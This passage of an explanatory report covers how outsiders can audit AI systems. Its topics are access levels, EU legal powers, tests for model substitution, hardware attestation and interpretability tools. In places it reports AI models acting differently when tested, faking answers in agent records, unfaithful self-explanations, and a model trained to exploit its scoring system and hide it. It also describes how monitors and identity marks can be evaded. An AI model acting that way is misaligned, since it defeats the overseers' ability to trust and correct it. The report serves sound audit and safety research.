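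A language model may behave differently in a test than in use, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that what an auditor sees in a black-box test is sure to match what the AI system does in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research was concerned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might reflect the model's awareness of being tested.

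An auditor with only black-box access also cannot see the choices a developer made. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Cen and Alur recount that the company's data scientists later found that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and that the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula early on could at least have asked the company to justify it.

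To decide how much access an audit needs beyond the minimum, Cen and Alur treat the audit as a statistical test of a precise claim. Write f for the system and g(f) for a measure of how far it exceeds what the rules allow, so that it complies if g(f) ≤ 0. One of their examples limits the worst case:

g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, taken over all inputs x in a set S

For the clinic, S might be every message a patient could send about retinoids, ℓ the harm the reply could do, and η the most harm the clinic will tolerate. A single dangerous reply would prove that the assistant fails, but however many safe replies the auditor saw, some untried message might still get a dangerous one. To rule that out, the auditor would need other grounds, which deeper access is one way to get. If the clinic cared only about the average reply, a good random sample of real questions might be enough.

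An auditor who assumes that a system complies until the evidence shows otherwise will report that it complies if she has too little access to find the fault. A verdict of "no evidence of a problem" is therefore worth much less from an auditor with a chat window and three days than from one with AL3.

### The case for restriction

Providers have real reasons to be careful. Hurel and colleagues, whose work had Google's support and drew on 39 experts, list seven security risks of outside access:

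- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
- ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Some of these risks arise even with modest access. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can reveal facts about a model's size and design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only version of the model to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Staff also have to spend time setting up and supervising all this access.

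The usual answer to worries about theft is to let inspectors test the model without giving them a copy. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which an auditor could run any white-box analysis while the weights stay on the provider's servers. An auditor could also develop her tests on a mock model and have the provider run them on the real one. Another option is a secure enclave, protected hardware that can process one party's secrets without revealing them to another. These methods are not fully mature. Charnock and colleagues say that privacy-preserving tools need to become more efficient at large scale and that enclaves still require all the parties to be online at once. There is also no simple rule about what is safe to share. A small subset of the weights is probably harmless, according to Casper and colleagues, but certain combinations of weights and internal activity could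 let someone reconstruct the model. Somebody would therefore have to settle disputes over particular requests.

For the deepest access, inspectors can work on the provider's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts who inspect nuclear facilities on site. Financial auditors handle sensitive information under confidentiality terms and conflict-of-interest rules, and AI companies already rely on confidentiality agreements with their staff. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, since rivals regularly try to recruit them.

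These replies address concerns about theft better than concerns about know-how, because an inspector will remember what she has seen even if a contract penalizes her for disclosing it. They are weakest on staff time, since every safeguard needs someone to run it, though a dedicated contact person and standard terms would help somewhat. Even so, Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies, and the arrangements companies have already made with government institutes suggest they are right.

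Security is also a convenient argument for a company that wants to avoid scrutiny. While lobbying on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Most of the security argument has little bearing on what the clinic wants, since nobody could steal a model by reading a small firm's instructions about retinoids.

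### Who can demand access by law

The European Commission has the broadest legal power described here. Under the current text of *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the information the office has already gathered is insufficient. It can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate large-scale ("systemic") risks. The Commission can request access for these evaluations and appoint independent experts to carry them out.

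Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors are testing. When it assesses an outside expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

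While the rules were in draft, CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, argued for more safeguards to keep the Commission's access proportionate. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, supported the broad powers. The final text requires that access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", but it still allows employee-level access.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Staffing may limit the office more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan,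 *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), whereas Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

The Code of Practice gives outside evaluators a weaker claim to access, since its commitments apply only to signatories. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is comparably safe to an earlier one or they cannot find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which could mean current best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and treat AL1 as the minimum, but they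 admit the text is open to other readings. The Code is more specific about what the AI Office receives. A signatory's report to the Office must include the model's system prompt and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

In the United States, developers' agreements to give the government access are formally voluntary, but companies may not feel free to refuse. Hurel and colleagues describe voluntary testing agreements between developers and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it said that it did not create a licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. *The Many Open Questions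 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis published in October, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

A clinic or a patient has no comparable power over a model. In the EU, they can use a complaint tool to report a suspected breach by a provider that the AI Office supervises, as described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The software firm can complain through a separate channel about the provider of the model it builds on. A complaint might lead the AI Office to look inside a model, but it would not give the person who complained the same access.

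The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people who are subject to certain fully automated decisions to meaningful information about the logic involved. If an insurer's software refused to pay for a patient's drug, she could ask why, and the answer might help her contest the refusal. She would not get the weights or the training data, or see how the software treats other people. Casper and colleagues note that language models' accounts of their own decisions tend not to be faithful to their actual reasoning, so an insurer that simply asked its model for a reason could give her a plausible but false one. A patient who asks the clinic's assistant about ibuprofen probably has no right to an explanation, because the assistant has given her information and has not decided anything about her.

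## Knowing which model is answering

An inspector's findings about one model may not apply to its replacement, even if she spent a month studying the first model's weights. Suppose the clinic's pharmacist asks the assistant 200 questions on Monday, and on Tuesday the model's provider moves the software firm's traffic to a cheaper model under the same name. She can no longer use her results to predict what patients will read, unless the two models happen to behave alike.

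### Changes under the same name

A service can differ from the model that somebody checked in at least six ways, and several of them involve no dishonesty:

- The provider runs a smaller model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of charging for a version of Llama with 405 billion weights and running one with 70 billion.
- The provider stores each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 16. Engineers call this quantization. It saves memory and slightly changes the probabilities of words.
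- The provider retrains the model, perhaps to block a newly discovered way round its safeguards.
- Somebody changes the system prompt. This happened to the version of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.
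- The provider routes some requests to a different model, perhaps only at busy times.
- The software that runs the model has a fault, so the right weights produce the wrong words.

Outsiders have found many signs of such differences. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues that found a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the published weights. *KBF* (2026) flagged 7 of 28 services on six reselling platforms as inconsistent with the models they advertised.

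The worst results come from unofficial resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three resellers, and 11 failed a test meant to recognise a model from its characteristic replies. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. This gap shows that the resellers' service is not equivalent to the official one, but not why. The clinic's software firm buys directly from a large provider, which is probably much safer, but the chat window would look the same if the firm switched to a reseller to save money.

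### The problem as a statistical test

Cai and colleagues state the problem formally. Write π for the range of prompts that a user sends, P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the promised model gives reply y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) for the probability that the service gives that reply. The user sees only samples from P_actual and has to decide between two hypotheses:

H₀: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every x drawn from π (the provider is honest)

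H₁: P_actual(y|x) ≠ P_spec(y|x) for some x drawn from π (the provider has substituted something)

Suppose the promised model starts its reply to the earlier question about ibuprofen and warfarin with "No" 90% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 80% of the time. The user can learn almost nothing from a single reply about which model wrote it. In 100 replies, though, she would expect about 90 to start with "No" if they came from the promised model and about 80 if they came from the substitute. Chance typically moves these counts by only three or four, so she could usually tell which model was answering.

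But if the provider sent only one question in ten to the substitute, the service would start its replies with "No" 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89% of the time. She would need more than 5,000 replies to distinguish 89% from 90% with a 5% risk of a false accusation and a 20% risk of missing the swap. Real tests need fewer replies because they use many prompts and look at more than the first word, but mixing makes the swap harder for them to detect too.

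The user also needs to know what P_spec is. If the model is open-weight, she can run the published weights herself. If it is closed, her only reference is the developer's own service. Comparing a reseller's replies with that service's could show that the reseller is serving a different model, but it couldn't show that the developer had switched models, because the developer can change the reference too. To detect that, she could only compare the service's current replies with its past ones, if she had saved enough of them.

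### Tests that need only text

Users cannot reliably identify a model by asking it what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models often gave their family name and developer, but gave correct details such as their size or numerical precision less than 5% of the time. Adding a system prompt that identified the model as Meta's Llama usually made it give the wrong name.

A second approach is to train a classifier to recognise each model's style. Earlier researchers had used such classifiers to tell different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models of one series about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues tried this on full-precision and quantized versions of the same model, the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance.

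Model equality testing, devised by Gao and colleagues, compares two batches of replies to the same prompts. It counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position, and checks whether replies from the same source agree more than replies from different sources. The auditor then shuffles the two batches together many times to see how big a difference chance alone would produce. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, the test detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It detected them more often for larger models, but when only a fifth of the replies came from the quantized version, it flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

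Newer tests cope better with mixtures. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, runs the promised model's weights on each reply to see how surprising that model would have found it. The surprise s of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. If H is the average surprise the model would expect at that point and σ² is its variance, the reply's score is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

with both sums taken over all the tokens in the reply. An honest provider's choice of temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the scores together, so the method first picks the single temperature that brings their total closest to zero. It then counts the replies that still score above 3. With 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute wrote one reply in ten, it caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13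 of 16 settings. It had one complete failure, an older Qwen release on the developer's own platform, which it never caught at that rate under ordinary user settings, even with 400 requests. The test also needs the promised model's weights, which rules out most of the best-known chat products.

False accusations are a serious problem for this kind of test, because H₀ as written counts any change of settings as a substitution. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried six existing methods on honest services for coding agents, and every method flagged an honest provider under some permitted setting. Three of them flagged every service that had only switched off the model's reasoning. Collecting more evidence can make this worse, since it makes a harmless difference easier to detect. CertClaim's own method starts with a list of permitted configurations and checks whether any single one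 explains all the evidence. On average, it ranked a substitute as more suspicious than an honest service over 99% of the time, compared with less than 77% for each earlier method.

A test that allows changes to the system prompt is fair to the provider, but a new system prompt could stop a clinic's assistant from asking about pregnancy. The pharmacist could therefore have excellent evidence that the weights were the promised ones and still need to repeat her 200 questions.

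### Benchmark scores and word probabilities

A user can also give the service a standard exam and compare its score with the published one. This requires only text, and would expose a drop as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found on medical questions. But an exam is nearly useless for detecting quantization. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Cai and colleagues measured 78.17% for Llama 3 70B and 77.84% for its 8-bit version, while the 8-bit version of Gemma 2 scored slightly higher than the original. A provider that does not disclose its temperature setting can blame a low score on the temperature. It could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model. The pharmacist's own questions would be harder to recognise, as long as she did not publish them.

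Word probabilities are much more informative than words. Chauvin and colleagues propose repeatedly sending a model the letter "x" and asking for one token in reply, together with the probabilities of the most likely candidates. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages their logarithms and tests whether the averages have changed. In experiments on five small open-weight models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost about $0.14, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

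Chauvin and colleagues used the method to monitor 189 commercial services for over four months. They detected likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per service per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.9 at another, Nebius, which suggests that changes are routine. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new chips, or show that the provider was serving the promised model when monitoring began. The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. A provider can also stop returning them at any time.

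### Marking the reasoning summary

Many services now show a summary of the model's reasoning alongside the answer. In October 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, proposed using it to carry a hidden mark. Their system, SUMMARK, works in four steps:

1. An auditor gives each registered model its own secret list, containing about 30% of the tokens in its vocabulary.
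2. The auditor trains a small add-on for each model, which makes its summaries use the listed tokens more often than usual. The provider switches this on only when writing summaries.
3. When a service claims to be running a certain model, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary. If the count is C, and genuine summaries of that length have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the score is Z = (C − μ)/σ.
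4. A score below a preset threshold suggests that a different model wrote the summary.

With the false alarm rate set at 1%, SUMMARK caught an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on code. The four models tested were small, with at most 7 billion weights each. Quantization was sometimes much harder to detect. On code, SUMMARK caught the 8-bit version of the smallest model only 3.6% of the time.

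The provider has to take part, so a user cannot run this test on an unwilling company. More seriously, the mark is in the summary, so a provider could have the promised model write the summary while a cheaper one writes the answer. Putting summaries through a bilingual rewrite also damaged the mark, and average detection on mathematics fell to 79%. When the researchers trained a substitute model to imitate marked summaries, the auditor accepted up to 62.9% of its forgeries.

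### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

In the best-documented case of an unnoticed change, Anthropic says it did not mean to alter its model's answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published on 17 September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run Claude.

The first problem began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so if one message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too.

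The second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so a few people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

The third arose at about the same time, from an attempt to improve how the software picks tokens. Engineers removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Removing it exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The software then sometimes failed to consider the most likely token. In the ibuprofen example, that would remove "No" and leave "Yes". The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

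Users noticed that something was wrong. One blogger, in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), complained of "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions". But other people were getting normal answers, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether a bad reply came from a fault, a different model, random variation or their own prompt. Users could not check word probabilities because Anthropic's interface did not return them, according to Cai and colleagues' survey of providers that March. At the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who asked 20 separate test questions would have had only about a 15% chance of having any of them sent to the wrong server.

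Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's status notice of 9 September, acknowledged two of the faults and denied ever intentionally degrading quality because of demand. The detailed account makes the denial more believable, but users still had to take the company's word for it.

Anthropic had far more access than its users, but its checks missed the faults too. It ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the model, and released changes to small groups first. The tests did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not connect them with that day's traffic change. The company has since promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the systems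 customers use. It also asked users to keep sending complaints, because specific examples had helped it isolate the faults.

### Attestation

All the tests so far infer a model's identity from what it writes. Hardware attestation gets at identity more directly, by having a chip sign a statement of the software its server is running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a large working example, which Apple built to protect the privacy of requests that its phones and computers send to AI models on its servers. In outline, it works like this:

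1. Each server has a chip with a secret key that nobody should be able to copy. Apple issues a certificate for the key after inspecting the hardware.
2. The server computes a measurement of its software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It refuses to run code that Apple has not signed.
3. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement.
4. Apple publishes the measurements of its software releases in a public log, which it cannot edit later without detection.
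5. The user's phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the log. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.
6. Apple publishes the software itself, so that researchers can inspect it and confirm that it matches the log.

A provider could use the same method to show which model it runs, by including a fingerprint of the weights. Cai and colleagues consider this the most robust defence against substitution. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, a small model on a protected chip handled about 3% less text per second than it did without the protection. The main barrier is that providers have to choose to offer it.

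If the chip and its keys are sound, attestation proves which software a server is running, but not that the software works well. A model that recommended ibuprofen to every patient on warfarin could still pass. So could a server with Anthropic's compiler bug, because the chip would have measured the bug as part of the software. Users could have learned from attestation that the software had changed in late August, but not that the change was harmful.

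The phone does the matching automatically, but its owner cannot read the software behind the fingerprint and depends on specialists to do so. Apple offers them some of the source code, tools for running the software on a Mac, and rewards of up to $1,000,000 for finding serious flaws (*Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). The security firm NCC Group (2025) examined selected parts of a comparable Google service, including the source code of one server component. Google described an outside auditor's approval of the design as a first step, with more attestation to follow.

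Someone also has to vouch for the keys. The security firm Trail of Bits warned in *PCC* (2024) that users get only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple has partly addressed this in the version of Private Cloud Compute that runs in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, components that could leak user data there must have attestation from at least two independent vendors. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust.

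### Published system prompts

A published system prompt is like the software in Apple's log, except that users can read it and it usually lacks a signature. When Anthropic publishes the core instructions for a Claude model, a user can see what the company says it sends, but she cannot independently confirm that her own conversation began with that text. Asking the model to repeat its instructions would not confirm this either, since it might refuse or make something up. A provider could let users check by including the prompt in what the chip measures.

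Even with a signed prompt, users would not know how the prompt affects the model. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more detail, and to write no more than 25 words between tool uses. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained about quality, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

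Publishing prompts still helps the clinic, because a dated prompt shows when the instructions changed. The software firm could agree to send the pharmacist each new version of its own prompt before using it. She could object immediately if the line about pregnancy and retinoids disappeared, but if the firm only asked for shorter answers, she would have to run her questions again to see whether the assistant still gave the warnings.

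## What it takes to read a model's internals

Someone with the model's weights could try to find what inside the model produces the warning about retinoids, and check whether it still works after each change of prompt, instead of asking 200 questions again. Interpretability researchers have explained some individual replies in roughly this way, but nobody can yet do it reliably across the range of questions that patients ask. Even trying takes equipment and skills that most users lack.

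### Equipment

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the processors that do the calculation. For a model with one trillion weights at one byte each, and processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the arithmetic is:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1,000 gigabytes

1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so at least 13 processors

The clinic would need all 13 processors just to load the model, or 25 at two bytes per weight. Conversations take up more memory, as does anything an inspector records while the model runs. A smaller model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each takes 54 gigabytes and fits on a single processor of this kind. One with 8 billion takes 16 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold.

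Studying a model's internals often takes more computing resources than loading the model. Interpretability researchers mostly study activations, the numbers that a model calculates for each token. Unlike the model's weights, activations change from one prompt to the next. Suppose a model has 60 layers (successive stages of calculation), and each produces 8,000 numbers per token at two bytes each. That comes to about a megabyte per token, so recording the activations for a billion tokens of text would take about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* describes a set of interpretability tools for the company's open-weight Gemma 3 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Making the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters.

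### Probes

A probe is a small program that looks for one piece of information in a model's activations. The auditor who tried to guess users' politics from a model's internal activity used one.

To build a probe for the clinic's assistant, a researcher could collect messages about medicines and label each one by whether the drug is dangerous in pregnancy. She would record the activations h₁, h₂ and so on at one layer as the model read each message. Then she would fit a set of numbers w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant b, so that the score

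w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

was high for the dangerous drugs and low for the others. The fitting is easy for anyone who can program, and takes little computing. Choosing the examples is harder, because a probe can latch on to anything that separates the two groups. If women had written most of the messages about dangerous drugs, she might have built a detector of women's messages. She would test for this with new messages in which the two things came apart.

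A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study by Basu and colleagues that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazard information inside a model and seeing it in the output. A probe could therefore work very well on the clinic's assistant even if the assistant failed to warn patients.

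Much recent work uses probes to look for lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) had one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, process records of a Gemini model carrying out tasks, and probed GLM's activations for signs that Gemini had falsified something. Given one record with falsification and one without, the probe would score the falsified one higher about 98% of the time. But a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified records, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. If the 2% setting worked equally well on the assistant's replies, and one reply in 100 was false, then out of 10,000 replies the probe would flag about 57 of the 100 false ones and 198 honest ones.

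A probe that works in one setting may also fail in another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier probes and found that one type, trained on plain factual statements, can perform poorly in chat settings. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that a single general deception probe improved the standard accuracy score by only 0.032, whereas picking the best probe for each kind of deception could have improved it by 0.108. The larger figure relies on picking the probes with hindsight, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that an inspector who knows the kind of deception in advance could achieve a similar gain.

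### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can also try to list what a model represents without deciding beforehand what to look for. Examining the model's artificial neurons one at a time does not produce such a list, because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons.

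A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. Building and using one goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers record activations from a large amount of text.
2. They train the autoencoder to turn each activation h into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild h from that list. If ĥ is the rebuilt version, training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty for using too many of the numbers at once.
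3. Each place in the longer list is a "feature". A person or a language model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and gives it a name.
4. To test the name, researchers turn the feature up or down and see whether the model's output changes as the name would suggest.

If the assistant's model had a feature for blood thinners that was active on both "warfarin" and "the thinner ones", that would be some evidence that the model connects the two. It can also take fewer features than neurons to describe how a model works. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), about 100 features explained most of a tiny model's behaviour in making verbs agree with their subjects, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But the features depended on a leftover part of the model's activity that nobody had interpreted, and removing that part severely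 disrupted the model.

Naming features takes a lot of judgement. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder and made many mistakes in naming features, even for arithmetic. For example, they mistook a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 for a feature for sums ending in 5. Features can also be too narrow. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and found no feature active on all twelve. A feature named "warns about pregnancy" might likewise cover only some of the assistant's warnings about pregnancy.

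*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. On activations from real models, autoencoders with partly random features did nearly as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the features were and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. A plausible name for a feature and a successful edit are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that an autoencoder has found the model's true features.

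Autoencoders have also disappointed as practical tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that they did not consistently outperform simpler methods at finding information in activations. Konrad and colleagues cite a comparison in which prompting and fine-tuning changed models' behaviour more effectively than autoencoders did. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, although the release includes autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models it covers.

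### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. Attribution graphs try to trace the steps for one prompt and one token of the reply. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give the example of Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To find out how it did so, they used this method:

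1. They trained a network with 30 million features to imitate the parts of the model that process each token.
2. They substituted these features for the original parts. Where the imitation fell short on this prompt, they added "error nodes" to make up the difference, so that the output matched exactly.
3. They calculated how strongly each active feature pushed each later one. This is the feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection.
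4. They removed the connections that mattered least and grouped similar features by hand.
5. They changed features in the original model to see whether the graph had predicted the effects.

The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside a direct one from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

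Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person usually needed one to two hours to work out the overall picture, and checking it could take longer. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate some of the grouping and labelling.

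Other measures show roughly how much the graphs leave out. Without error nodes, Ameisen and colleagues' best imitation of a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which compares four designs, reports a replacement score of 0.617 for the best, meaning that about 62% of the influence running from the prompt to the answer passed only through features. The rest went through at least one error node. The same design scored 0.902 on a measure that gives partial credit. Neither score measures how much of the model's behaviour anyone understands, because a person still has to interpret the features correctly.

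The known failures would matter to the clinic:

- The graphs take for granted which earlier words the model draws on. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, but the graph did not show how it had picked out 1945. Later work in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes this research, partly fills the gap.
- Unusual text can produce almost nothing but error nodes. This happened with a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, and it might happen with badly misspelled drug names.
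- The graphs normally show only active features. They may not explain why the assistant failed to ask about pregnancy, if the reason is that something stayed inactive.

Lindsey and colleagues warn that an audit using their method would have "a very significant likelihood" of missing the computation that mattered for safety. They say that an audit that found no problem should only modestly reduce suspicion.

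### Translating activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method whose output anyone can read. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words, and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The first copy gets a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. In the paper's tests, the descriptions preserved 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

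The method has helped find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the reply began, which led the researchers to suspect the training data. They found training examples where someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports a test on a model that the company had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents had to work out the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Agents that could read the descriptions but not the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without the descriptions, even when they had other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement,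 but the agents still missed the motive in more than eight attempts out of ten, which is too often to give anyone much reassurance.

The descriptions also contain false statements at a substantial rate. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the text, but she can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens, and try to confirm them by other means. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that more training under the standard recipe made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. A different training signal limited these additions.

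The method also takes a lot of computing. Training the software that describes the activations of a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors for the main stage alone. This describer then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering every token of a long conversation is impractical. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an auditor will often receive a fine-tuned copy of a model, and that training a new describer for each copy would cost more than the audit. When the researchers used the existing describer on models fine-tuned to conceal a word, it named the word at 14–27% of positions.

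In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the false claims and got better results on most of their tests. But they also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods based on activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The pharmacist wants to know whether a correct answer about "ibuprofen with warfarin" will stay correct when a patient rewords the question. On this evidence, looking inside the model would not yet help her predict that.

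### What a non-specialist can do with public tools

Outsiders can start with Neuronpedia, a public website where people can explore the insides of some open-weight models. Visitors can look at features of Google's Gemma 2 models there without writing code, according to Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent*. The site also hosts Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which is a beginner's introduction, as well as a demonstration of Gemma Scope 2, attribution graphs for selected models, and descriptions from natural language autoencoders. Google DeepMind provides a tutorial notebook for people who can program a little.

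A motivated pharmacist could spend an evening typing in sentences about blood thinners, seeing which features became active, and reading the passages that the features' names were based on. She could also turn a feature up and see how the replies changed. Afterward she would probably understand much better how language models work and have some good questions for the software firm.

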